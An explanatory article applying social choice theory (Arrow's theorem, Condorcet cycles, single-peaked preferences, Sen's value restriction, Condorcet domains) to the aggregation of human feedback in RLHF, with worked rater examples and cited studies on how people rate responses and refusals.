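# Restricted preference domains and majority cycles in human feedback on AI outputs

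## Majority cycles and the assumption that any ranking may occur

In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective one, a domain restriction is a limit on which rankings of the alternatives can occur. Theorists became interested in such limits because without them, majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Even when each person's preferences are consistent, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that if people may rank the alternatives in any way, every method of combining their rankings, not just majority voting, violates at least one of a short list of modest conditions.

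Researchers now apply Arrow's theorem to artificial intelligence because companies train language models on the judgements of many people who disagree with one another. The theorem's assumption that any ranking may occur matters here too. If the people who judge a model's answers could hold only certain kinds of rankings, majority voting among them would never produce a cycle, and the theorem would not apply.

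### From comparisons to a reward model

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt and two possible responses, and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, typically a neural network, which gives each response a single number. They adjust the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, then train the language model to produce responses with high reward.

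Developers usually connect the numbers to the choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, write it as follows, where r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))]

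The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal and about 73 per cent when the first response leads by one point. The formula assumes that, apart from noise, a single score per response, the same for all raters, explains every comparison. When raters want different things, fitting the model still combines their preferences, in what Conitzer and colleagues call "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

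### A cycle among three responses

In an invented example, a user writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks what to do. Response A is two sentences advising the user to take ibuprofen and to see a doctor if the pain lasts the week. Response B is a full page on possible causes and warning signs. Response C declines to give medical advice and tells the user to call a doctor. Three raters rank the responses.

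| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Each rater has a coherent reason for their ranking. Rater 1 wants usable help quickly. Rater 2 worries about a missed warning sign, and so ranks the thorough answer first and the breezy one last. Rater 3 thinks a chatbot should stay out of medicine and, if it must answer, should say as little as possible.

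A profile is a list of all the raters' rankings of the same responses. Its majority relation places one response above another when more raters prefer the first than prefer the second. In a profile where three raters rank responses A, B and C, raters 1 and 3 might prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 might prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 might prefer C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the pattern in 1785. Each response wins three of its six comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one.

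The groups need not be equal in size. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, gives a table in which 30 per cent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. He uses it to illustrate that voting rules can disagree, but the rankings also form a majority cycle: output 1 beats output 2 by 55 to 45, output 2 beats output 3 by 75 to 25, and output 3 beats output 1 by 70 to 30. Conitzer and colleagues construct a cycle among 23 voters in which three voting rules pick three different winners. C wins under the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places. B wins under ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority, 12 to 11.

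A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority. A group can have one and still have no majority ranking, because the responses below it may form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which the fourth beats the other three with majorities of 53, 52 and 51 per cent, while those three form a cycle.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three responses: y₁ beats y₂, and so on down to yᵣ, which beats y₁. If yᵣ beats y₂, then removing y₁ leaves a shorter cycle, which contradicts the supposition. So y₂ beats yᵣ, and y₁, y₂ and yᵣ form a cycle of three. It is therefore enough to check responses three at a time when looking for cycles.

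### What a single score can represent

No set of scores can match all three majorities in the headache case, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures the raters' preferences if r(y) exceeds r(y′) whenever more than half of the raters prefer y to y′. They assume that no pair of responses ties, which is always true when an odd number of raters each give a strict ranking. Under this assumption, they prove that some reward captures the preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

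The less obvious half of the proof starts with a chain of all the responses in which each beats the next. Such a chain always exists when no pair ties. If there are no cycles, each response also beats everything further down the chain, because a defeat by a later response would create a cycle. Scores that decrease along the chain therefore give the majority winner of every pair the higher score.

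This definition requires only the right order. Bradley–Terry also restricts the percentages, because its odds multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A has to beat C by four to one. If a group prefers A to C by only three to two, its majority is still transitive and a score exists that captures it, but no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce its percentages. Even when a faithful score exists, training may not find it. Standard reward training on mixed raters tends towards a ranking by Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers a response to another response drawn at random.

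Liu and colleagues also show that if raters' rankings are random, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. We therefore need to know whether anything keeps real rankings from being random. Arrow's theorem depends on a closely related assumption, that any ranking may occur.

### Arrow's theorem and its first condition

The equivalence between scores and cycle-free majorities concerns one profile at a time. Arrow asked about a procedure that someone fixes before the profile is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in the form that has become standard. For raters and responses they come to this:

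- *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure yields a result for every possible profile, however each rater ranks the responses.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every rater strictly prefers one response to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective order of two responses depends on how the raters order those two, whatever they think of a third.
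- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no rater whose strict preferences prevail in every profile.

With three or more responses, no procedure meets all five.

The domain condition is demanding because the procedure must handle every possible profile of rankings. Three responses can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three raters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. The condition requires variety in the possible rankings, not in the responses, so three nearly identical answers satisfy it as well as three very different ones if raters might rank them in any way.

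Arrow required a procedure to handle every possible set of rankings because it might have to be chosen before anyone knows people's preferences. A developer who chooses a training method before collecting any comparisons is in the same position. Arrow also wrote that if it is known beforehand that each person cares only about their own consumption, then only profiles of that type should be admissible. Knowledge about raters could justify a similar restriction.

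Knowing a little about how raters rank responses may not be enough to rule out cycles, though. Typical proofs of the theorem need only three alternatives that people may rank in any order. If raters may rank even one triple of responses in any order, the headache profile can occur in that triple. A restriction that prevents majority cycles therefore has to apply to every triple.

Majority voting is the natural procedure to try to keep, because it already satisfies most of Arrow's conditions. It satisfies weak Pareto and independence on every profile. Weak Pareto holds because if all raters prefer one response to another, then a majority does. Independence holds because comparing two responses requires only counting the raters who prefer each. Leaving ties aside, majority voting fails social ordering only on profiles with a cycle. On a domain that excludes those profiles, it therefore meets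 all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

Majority rule satisfies non-dictatorship only if the domain is varied enough that each rater is outvoted on some pair in some profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a member of a committee of three who has no opinions and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. His ranking always matches another member's, so he is always in the majority. This makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he leads nobody.

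Arrow's theorem still holds for procedures that must handle every profile, but restricting the domain makes one of its premises false. Other ways out have drawbacks. One could require strict collective preferences to be transitive but not indifference, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this allows only oligarchies, in which each member of some group holds a veto. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual lesson for ranked preferences is to weaken independence. In model training, the order of two responses could then depend on which other responses the developers happened to sample. Much of the appeal of restricting the domain is that it leaves independence intact.

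Work on human feedback has mostly given the domain condition little attention. Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in 2023, together with a related theorem of Amartya Sen's about individual rights. He lists Pareto, independence, transitivity and the absence of a dictator as axioms, but not unrestricted domain, which enters only through his framework's assumption that raters may hold any weak ordering. He concludes that a voting rule satisfying the first three axioms must give one rater all authority. This therefore sounds unconditional, but it depends on which preferences raters can hold. Conitzer and colleagues, who credit Mishra with the application, do state the requirement that a procedure work for any family of preferences.

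### Three aims to keep apart

A restriction on rankings could achieve any of three different things: a transitive majority, a rule that meets Arrow's remaining conditions, or a rule that raters cannot manipulate.

Whether the majority relation is transitive depends on the particular profile of rankings. Ties can prevent it from being a ranking even when there is no strict majority cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three responses C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both raters prefer C to A. A profile that happens to avoid cycles also guarantees less than a preference restriction does. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, point out that many restrictions still hold after any raters or responses are removed, whereas a profile in which some response loses to no other can produce a majority cycle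 when a single rater is removed.

The second aim, finding some rule that meets Arrow's remaining conditions, does not strictly require a transitive majority. Suppose the developers knew that only the headache profile could arise. Majority voting cycles on that profile, but a procedure that always returns the ranking A, C, B satisfies every condition except unrestricted domain, because the raters are not unanimous on any pair, there is no other profile to compare, and each rater disagrees with the ranking on at least one pair. This procedure also ignores the raters completely, so meeting Arrow's conditions on a small domain can be worth very little.

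Requiring fairness closes the gap. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, require that a rule satisfy Pareto and independence, give every voter equal weight, treat all alternatives alike, and pick a single winner except in rare cases of exact ties. They prove that if any rule meets these conditions on a given set of permitted rankings, majority rule does too. Majority rule meets them exactly when no three alternatives have a full cyclic pattern among the permitted rankings.

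Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a separate impossibility theorem about manipulation. With three or more alternatives and no limit on rankings, as Elkind and colleagues put it, voters can manipulate any non-trivial voting rule by misreporting their preferences. Restricting the rankings helps here too. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, add resistance to manipulation by individuals and coalitions to their earlier requirements. They find that on any domain where some rule can meet all the requirements, majority rule is the only one that does. A rater whose true ranking fits the restriction may still report one that does not, but they show that an extension of majority rule handles this case on any domain without Condorcet cycles. Their guarantee applies to majority rule, however, and a company that fits a Bradley–Terry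 model to the same raters' choices is using a different procedure.

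## Single-peaked preferences over model outputs

The best-known restriction that prevents majority cycles applies to alternatives that can be ordered along a line. The economist Duncan Black described it in 1948, and Arrow arrived at it independently in 1951. Black had in mind groups that choose a quantity, such as a tax rate. As Elkind and colleagues observe, we would expect a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent to prefer 40 per cent to 70 per cent. Language model responses also vary in length, in how much they hedge, and in how much of a risky request they fulfil. If raters judged such responses the way the politician judges tax rates, their majority preferences would never cycle.

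### Peaks and valleys

A rater's ranking is single-peaked on a line of responses if, of any two responses on the same side of the rater's favourite, the rater prefers the one nearer the favourite. A profile is single-peaked if every rater's ranking is single-peaked on the same line.

The definition uses only the order of responses along the line, not the distances between them, so it doesn't determine how a rater compares responses on opposite sides of their favourite. Someone whose ideal answer has 200 words may rank a 150-word answer above a 1,000-word one, or the reverse. Nobody has to specify the line in advance. The preferences are single-peaked if at least one ordering of the responses fits all the raters, even if that ordering has no obvious meaning.

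A ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley, which is a response that the rater places below both a response to its left and a response to its right. This condition is often easier to check. To prove the equivalence, first suppose a ranking has a valley at b, with a on its left and c on its right. The rater's favourite is not b, so it lies to one side. If it lies on the left, b stands between the favourite and c, and single-peakedness would require the rater to prefer b to c, which the rater does not. If it lies on the right, the same argument applies to a. Conversely, suppose a ranking has no valley and b stands between the favourite and a more distant response d. The rater prefers the favourite to b, so they must also prefer b to d, or b would be a valley. Black's definition was close to the version with peaks, and Arrow's to the version without valleys.

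When preferences are single-peaked, no rater ranks the middle one of any three responses last among the three. So if each of three responses comes last for some rater, no ordering of them makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. This is the case in the headache example from the previous section, where A, B and C each came last for one rater. If we order those responses by how much medical advice they give, for instance, we get C (the refusal), A (the breezy two sentences), B (the full page). Rater 2 liked B best, C second and A least, which puts the middle response last.

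### Why the majority cannot cycle

Suppose five raters compare answers of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, and each has a different favourite. The median favourite is 200 words. It beats the 100-word answer with the votes of the raters who favour 200, 400 and 800 words, because 200 is either their favourite or lies between 100 and their favourite. It beats the 800-word answer with the votes of those who favour 50, 100 and 200 words.

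The argument works for any single-peaked profile, and the general result is the median voter theorem. We order an odd number of raters by their favourites and call the middle rater's favourite m. The middle rater and everyone further right prefer m to any response on its left, while the middle rater and everyone further left prefer m to any response on its right. Each of these groups is a majority, so m is a Condorcet winner.

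The theorem yields only a winner, but a full ranking follows from it. Removing m from the line leaves preferences over the other responses single-peaked, so those responses also have a Condorcet winner. That winner ranks second, and repeating the step gives the rest of the ranking.

There is also a direct proof. With an odd number of raters there are no ties, so any cycle contains a cycle of three responses. Call the one in the middle of the line b and the other two a and c. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Any two majorities share at least one member, so some rater prefers c to a and a to b. That rater ranks b, the middle response, last, which is a valley. If the cycle runs the other way, the same argument works with a and c swapped. Every cycle therefore requires a rater with a valley, which a single-peaked profile cannot contain.

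A reward can therefore capture these majorities, by the result of Liu and colleagues. Its scores rise up to the median favourite and fall beyond it, because the majority ranking is single-peaked on the same line. However, the majority ranking need not match any rater's own ranking. Elkind and colleagues give an example on the line a, b, c, d in which three raters rank the alternatives a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, b, a, d. The majority ranking is b, c, a, d, which none of them holds.

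With an even number of raters, majority votes can tie. Suppose six raters have favourites of 50, 50, 100, 400, 400 and 800 words. The answers of 100, 200 and 400 words are then all undefeated, although the 200-word answer is nobody's favourite. Having several undefeated responses is harmless, but ties can also prevent the majority relation from being a ranking. In the earlier example of two raters, the rankings C, A, B and B, C, A are both single-peaked on the line A, C, B, yet B ties with both A and C while C beats A. Strict majorities still never cycle. Developers could restore a ranking by adding one fictitious rater with a fixed single-peaked ranking, but that ranking would then settle every tie.

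### The median rule and Moulin's theorem

Single-peaked preferences also make it harder for raters to gain by lying. Suppose the developers ask five raters for their favourite length and adopt the median. The favourites are again 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, so the target is 200. The rater who wants 400 words gains nothing by asking for 5,000, because the median is still 200. If they ask for 80, the median drops to 100, which is worse for them. A false report either leaves the median where it is or moves it away from the rater's favourite. If the developers used the average instead, a rater could gain by lying. The five favourites average 310 words, and the rater who wants 400 can raise the average to 400 by asking for 850.

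Groups of raters cannot gain by coordinating their reports either. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that must handle every preference profile.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules with this resistance. Fix a line and a number of raters, n, and consider every profile that is single-peaked on that line. Moulin looked for rules that treat all raters alike, never choose a response when everyone prefers some other one, and never reward a false report. He proved that these are exactly the rules of the form

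chosen response = median(t₁, …, tₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the raters' reported favourites and α₁ to αₙ₋₁ are points that the designer chooses in advance. Economists call these points phantom voters. The median is taken over 2n − 1 values, which is always an odd number, so the rule gives a single answer even when n is even. Moulin's own proof covered only rules that look at nothing except favourites, but later work showed that every rule with the other properties does so anyway.

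A designer can use the phantoms to make the rule more cautious. With 100 raters and a line running from strict to permissive answers to risky requests, the rule uses 99 phantoms. If all 99 sit at the strict end, the rule selects the strictest favourite that any rater reports. If 79 sit at the strict end and 20 at the permissive end, it selects the 21st strictest favourite, so 80 of the 100 raters want a policy at least that permissive. No rater can gain by exaggerating under either arrangement. This is consistent with Dasgupta and Maskin's result that only majority rule meets all their requirements, because unevenly placed phantoms favour some responses over others.

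Such a rule would need raters to name their favourite point on a line, whereas RLHF trains reward models on raters' choices between two finished texts.

### How much the condition excludes

We can count the single-peaked rankings for a fixed line by filling them in from the bottom. The last-place response must be at one of the two ends of the line. Once it is removed, the next-to-last response must be at one of the two ends of what is left, and so on until only the favourite remains. With m responses, there are m − 1 choices between two ends, so 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked.

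| Responses | Single-peaked rankings | All rankings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| 5 | 16 | 120 | 13% |
| 10 | 512 | 3,628,800 | 0.014% |

With three responses, single-peakedness rules out only the two rankings that put the middle response last. With ten, a random ranking has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being single-peaked.

Single-peakedness is a little easier to satisfy because the line can be chosen to fit the rankings. A single ranking of m responses is single-peaked on 2^(m−1) different lines, so one rater alone can never violate the condition. But if two raters have exactly opposite rankings, the only possible line is the order in which either of them ranks the responses, read in either direction. Every other rater's ranking must then be single-peaked on that line.

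People do not rank responses at random. If all raters cared only about length, and liked an answer less the further it was from their preferred length, their rankings would be single-peaked whether they compared three responses or a thousand. The count measures how much structure single-peakedness assumes, but data on raters' preferences are needed to tell whether they have that structure.

### Length, hedging, slant and strictness

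To find a valley, an experimenter needs one rater's ranking of at least three responses to the same prompt, and the responses should differ mainly in their position on the line. Average ratings across raters are a poor substitute because they can hide a rater's valley. Suppose one rater scores a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer 4, 3 and 7, and another scores them 1, 5 and 6. The averages rise from 2.5 to 4 to 6.5, although the first rater has a valley. Averages can also show a valley that no individual rater has. Scores of 7, 2 and 1 from one rater and 1, 2 and 7 from another average to 4, 2 and 4. Most of the evidence on these four lines consists of averages, or of measures other than preference.

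A rater whose preferences over length have a valley wants either a one-line answer or a thorough one, and finds a middling paragraph too long to glance at and too thin to rely on. Such raters are hard to detect in ordinary preference data because length is correlated with many other features. In the outputs that *JudgmentBench* (2026) used to compare ways of grading quality, the better text was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of pairs. Human judges picked the better text 66.9 per cent of the time, but we cannot tell from their choices alone whether they were responding to length or to quality. The researchers brought back 12 annotators for 300 more judgements on pairs in which the weaker text was now the longer one. This helps to separate length from quality, though they caution that rewriting a text to a target length may change its quality in other ways. Each judgement also still compares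 only two texts, and detecting a valley requires comparing three.

Two other experiments varied length more directly, but neither measured which length people preferred. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) compared how well people answered questions after seeing short, medium or long model outputs. When the model was wrong, people who saw a medium-length output were the most likely to answer correctly. UC Irvine (2025) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

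A doctor might have a valley on hedging if they value both a flat statement and a careful account of what is uncertain and why, but not an answer sprinkled with "may" and "possibly". In the UC Irvine experiment, confidence fell at each step as the model's wording went from high to medium to low certainty, but this measured belief rather than liking. Another experiment came closer to measuring preference. Its 156 participants played the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated advice from a language model, which expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty, which meant plainly worded advice, did best on trust, satisfaction and performance, so average satisfaction peaked in the middle. But each participant saw only one level of uncertainty, so the experiment could not have detected an individual with a valley.

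A left-leaning rater might rank an openly left-wing answer first, an openly right-wing one second because it at least takes a position, and a neutral one last. Some systems that combine ratings use models that rule out this ranking. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, describes the model behind Community Notes, a system in which users rate short notes for helpfulness. In a version with one ideological dimension, a rating depends on the note's general quality, the rater's general generosity, and the rater's position multiplied by the note's slant. Among notes of equal quality, each rater's scores therefore change linearly with slant, so a neutral note cannot score below both a left-wing and a right-wing one.

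Differences in quality produce valleys even in this model. If the neutral note is the worst written, raters near the centre will rank both partisan notes above it. These valleys cannot cause a cycle, because preference between any two notes still switches at most once along the line of raters, which is the single-crossing condition. The model cannot represent the left-leaning rater who despises neutrality, so fitting it to data does not test whether such raters exist.

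The most direct evidence concerns strictness of refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate responses to potentially risky requests, and collected 3,840 ratings. They used five strategies, which they treat as a spectrum:

- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information but nothing actionable
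- full compliance

On average, people reacted best to full compliance, next best to partial compliance, and worst to direct refusal. Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. This agrees with earlier work by Wester and colleagues. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that people in that work found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative or redirecting replies.

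These averages look almost single-peaked. Explanations did slightly better than redirections, which creates a small dip at redirection in the order listed above, but swapping those two strategies removes it. Individual preferences are harder to infer because each participant saw each refusal strategy only once, and always with a different category of request, so nobody ranked the strategies on a single request. Some people may also dislike the middle of this line. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and a rater who notices the vagueness may well prefer an open refusal.

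Scores from reward models suggest a valley more strongly than people's judgments do. Zheng and colleagues used five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge to score the same strategies. Partial compliance often scored lowest of the four strategies short of full compliance, below even direct refusal. On requests that look harmful on the surface, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever motive the user gave. A model that did both would rank partial compliance below responses on either side of it. The findings describe the models as a group, so they do not establish that any one model has this valley.

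### A cycle on the line from refusal to full answer

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. The model can refuse, explain in general terms how such locks work, or give step-by-step instructions. Three raters agree that these responses lie on a line from refusal through partial answer to full answer. The raters rank the responses as follows.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
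|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Full | Partial | Refusal |
| Middle | Refusal | Full | Partial |
| Worst | Partial | Refusal | Full |

Rater 1 considers the instructions harmless, but thinks a model that won't give them should say so openly and not waste the reader's time. Rater 2 thinks the general explanation is about right, and prefers too much help to none. Rater 3 wants the model to avoid the topic of locks, and the more it reveals, the more this rater objects. Only rater 1's preferences have a valley, because this rater ranks the general explanation below both the instructions and an open refusal.

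A majority prefers the full answer to the refusal (raters 1 and 2), the refusal to the partial answer (raters 1 and 3), and the partial answer to the full one (raters 2 and 3), so the majority preference cycles. No ordering of the responses on a line makes all three raters' preferences single-peaked, because each response is someone's last choice and single-peaked preferences never rank the middle of three options last.

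Now let each rater stand for a group. The full answer beats the refusal if groups 1 and 2 together contain more than half of the raters, that is, if group 3 contains less than half. The other two majorities work the same way, so the cycle persists as long as each group contains less than half of the raters.

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Full over refusal | Refusal over partial | Partial over full | Result |
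|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 35% | 65% | 55% | 80% | Cycle |
| 2% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 51% | 98% | Cycle |
| 10% | 55% | 35% | 65% | 45% | 90% | Partial, full, refusal |

A cycle can occur even when group 1, the one with the valley, is very small. If group 1 contains fewer than half the raters, there is a cycle exactly when the difference in size between groups 2 and 3 is smaller than group 1. Among 1,001 raters, one person with a valley is enough if the other 1,000 split evenly. So few suffice because, as the direct proof of transitivity shows, a cycle needs two majorities that overlap in people with a valley, and two majorities of 51 per cent can overlap by as little as 2 per cent of raters.

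A small group can create a cycle only when the other groups are closely matched, and the cycle is fragile. Two of its three majorities must be narrow, because neither can exceed one half by as much as group 1's share. If a few per cent of the raters move from group 3 to group 2 in the second row of the table, the cycle disappears. *Partial Single-Peakedness* discusses a simulation that gives some evidence that this fragility matters in general. Richard Niemi published it in 1969, using three alternatives and randomly drawn rankings. The majority was transitive more often when a larger share of voters had single-peaked rankings, and also when there were more voters. Real raters may be further from a cycle than random ones. If more than half of them shared the order that Zheng and colleagues found on average, with the full answer first, then the partial answer, then the refusal, the majority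 would have that order too.

The filing-cabinet example shows that majority preference can cycle even when responses differ in only one respect and all three raters agree on their order. Black's theorem is usually contrasted with the case of several dimensions, to which it does not extend, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. But even in one dimension, the theorem requires single-peaked preferences, which means that no rater ranks a halfway response below both of the responses it lies between. Whether that holds for refusals depends on whether raters see a partial answer as a compromise or as an evasion. If every rater saw it as an evasion and ranked it last, majority preference would be transitive again. The cycle arises because some raters see an evasion and others see a compromise.

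## Value restriction: a condition on every three responses

If all the filing-cabinet raters had ranked the partial answer last, their majority would have been transitive even though each ranking had a valley on the line from refusal to full answer. So preferences don't have to be single-peaked on the obvious line to prevent cycles. *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) gives a broader condition that covers single-peaked preferences and several patterns that Ken-ichi Inada and Benjamin Ward had identified after Black and Arrow.

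### Never best, never middle, never worst

A profile is value-restricted if every triple of responses contains one that no rater ranks best of the three, or one that no rater ranks middle, or one that no rater ranks worst. Both the response and the place it avoids may change from one triple to the next. Take three responses A, B and C, and let BCA stand for the ranking with B best and A worst. If B is the response that avoids a place, the condition takes one of these forms:

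| Form | Rankings that remain | Rankings excluded |
|---|---|---|
| B is never worst | ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA | ACB, CAB |
| B is never best | ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA | BAC, BCA |
| B is never middle | ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB | ABC, CBA |

A or C can play the same part, so there are nine versions in all, and each excludes two of the six rankings.

A ranking is single-peaked on a given line exactly when, among any three responses, it never ranks the middle one worst. *Local Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2024) defines single-peaked rankings this way. Rankings that are single-peaked on the same line therefore satisfy the never-worst form on every triple.

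The condition is weaker than single-peakedness if the never-worst response does not have to be the middle one of the three on a common line. Elkind and colleagues give an example in which two raters rank four responses ABCD and DBCA. Two raters can rank at most two members of a triple last, so every triple has a member that is never worst. But with A and D at the ends of the line, the first rater's ranking fits only the order A, B, C, D, and the second rater's fits only A, C, B, D, so the two rankings are not single-peaked on a common line.

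The never-best form corresponds to what economists call single-caved preferences, in which each rater has a least favourite point on the line and likes responses more the further they are from it. A group of raters would fit this form if, for example, nobody ranked a partial answer above both a refusal and a full answer.

The never-middle form arises when raters sort responses into two kinds before comparing responses of the same kind. If some raters want any help with the filing cabinet and the rest want the model to give none, the first group ranks the refusal last of the three responses and the second ranks it first. Preferences are group-separable if every set of two or more responses can be split into two parts so that each rater ranks one whole part above the other. Splitting m responses until each is alone takes m − 1 splits, and a rater can prefer either part at each split, so up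 to 2^(m−1) different rankings are possible, the same maximum as for single-peaked preferences.

Raters with group-separable preferences may disagree about which side of a distinction is better, but they must agree on which distinction comes first. For example, raters comparing a curt answer, a friendly answer and a friendly refusal might all separate the answers from the refusal first, even if some prefer the answers and others prefer the refusal.

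- Rater 1 wants an answer above all, and prefers it curt: curt answer, friendly answer, refusal.
- Rater 2 cares about tone first and about getting an answer second: friendly answer, refusal, curt answer.
- Rater 3 wants the model to refuse or, failing that, to be brief: refusal, curt answer, friendly answer.

Raters 1 and 3 sort the responses by whether they answer, and rater 2 sorts them by tone. The majority prefers the curt answer to the friendly one, the friendly answer to the refusal, and the refusal to the curt answer.

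### Why value restriction prevents cycles

The six rankings of three responses fall into two groups.

| Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|
| ABC | ACB |
| BCA | CBA |
| CAB | BAC |

Within each group, every response comes first once, second once and third once. Group 1 is the headache profile. Three raters with the rankings in group 2 produce the reverse cycle.

A triple is value-restricted exactly when at least one ranking from each group is missing, because a ranking from group 1 and a ranking from group 2 always put exactly one response in the same place, and no other ranking puts it there. For example, only ABC and CBA put B in the middle, so if neither occurs, B is never in the middle. The other eight pairs give the other eight versions of the condition in the same way. The proof in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) rests on this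 equivalence.

Suppose that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one rater. A rater who belongs to the first two majorities ranks the responses ABC, one who belongs to the second and third ranks them BCA, and one who belongs to the third and first ranks them CAB. All three rankings in group 1 therefore occur, so the triple is not value-restricted. By the same argument, the reverse cycle requires all of group 2. Value restriction therefore rules out every cycle of three. With an odd number of raters, this also rules out every longer cycle, so the majority relation is a ranking.

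The converse applies to the list of rankings that every rater may choose from, rather than the rankings they actually choose. If the list violates value restriction on some triple, it includes rankings that order the triple in all three ways found in one of the two groups, say group 1. Three raters who each choose a different one of these orderings produce a cycle. Larger odd numbers of raters can produce one too. With 1,001 raters, 500 could choose ABC, 500 BCA and one CAB. A then beats B by 501 to 500, B beats C by 1,000 to 1, and C beats A by 501 to 500.

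Elkind and colleagues credit Sen and Pattanaik's *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision* (1969) with the finding that value restriction is the broadest such guarantee. In *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023), Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues credit Ward with an equivalent 1965 result for strict rankings. He showed that a list of rankings never produces a cycle exactly when it contains no copy of Condorcet's original example.

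Developers often let raters mark two responses as equally good. Elsholtz and List extend the theorem to such raters by counting tied responses in every place they share. A rater who likes A best and finds B and C equal therefore counts as ranking B and C both middle and last. This makes value restriction harder to satisfy, because a tied response counts in more than one place. The condition excludes raters who find all three responses equal. To avoid majority ties, Elsholtz and List also assume that an odd number of raters have a strict preference between each pair of responses.

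### How many rankings can a guarantee allow?

Social choice theorists call a set of strict rankings a Condorcet domain if the majority preference is transitive whenever an odd number of raters each choose a ranking from the set. A larger domain leaves raters more freedom. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) lists the largest possible sizes, which are known exactly only for up to eight alternatives.

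| Responses | Single-peaked rankings | Largest Condorcet domain | All rankings | Largest domain as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 24 | 38% |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 120 | 17% |
| 6 | 32 | 45 | 720 | 6.3% |
| 7 | 64 | 100 | 5,040 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 128 | 224 | 40,320 | 0.6% |

A domain that mixes different forms of the condition can contain more rankings than the single-peaked domain. Peter Fishburn's alternating scheme numbers the responses and restricts how the middle-numbered response in each triple can be ranked. That response is never best of the three if its number is even, and never worst if its number is odd. With four responses, nine rankings satisfy these rules: 1234, 1324, 1342, 3124, 3142, 3412, 3421, 4312 and 4321.

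Fishburn conjectured that his scheme gives the largest domain for six and seven alternatives. Akello-Egwell and colleagues confirmed this by using a supercomputer to enumerate every Condorcet domain on up to seven alternatives to which no ranking can be added. For eight alternatives, the scheme gives 222 rankings. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023) found a domain with 224 in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives* and showed by exhaustive search that none is larger.

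Value restriction therefore allows more variety than single-peakedness, but with eight responses it still excludes more than 99 per cent of all rankings. The share it allows shrinks further as the number of alternatives grows. Ran Raz proved that the size of the largest domain grows at most exponentially with the number of alternatives, while the number of all rankings grows faster than any exponential. For 20 alternatives, the largest domain that Karpov and colleagues found has 3,155,366 rankings, about one in every 770 billion possible rankings.

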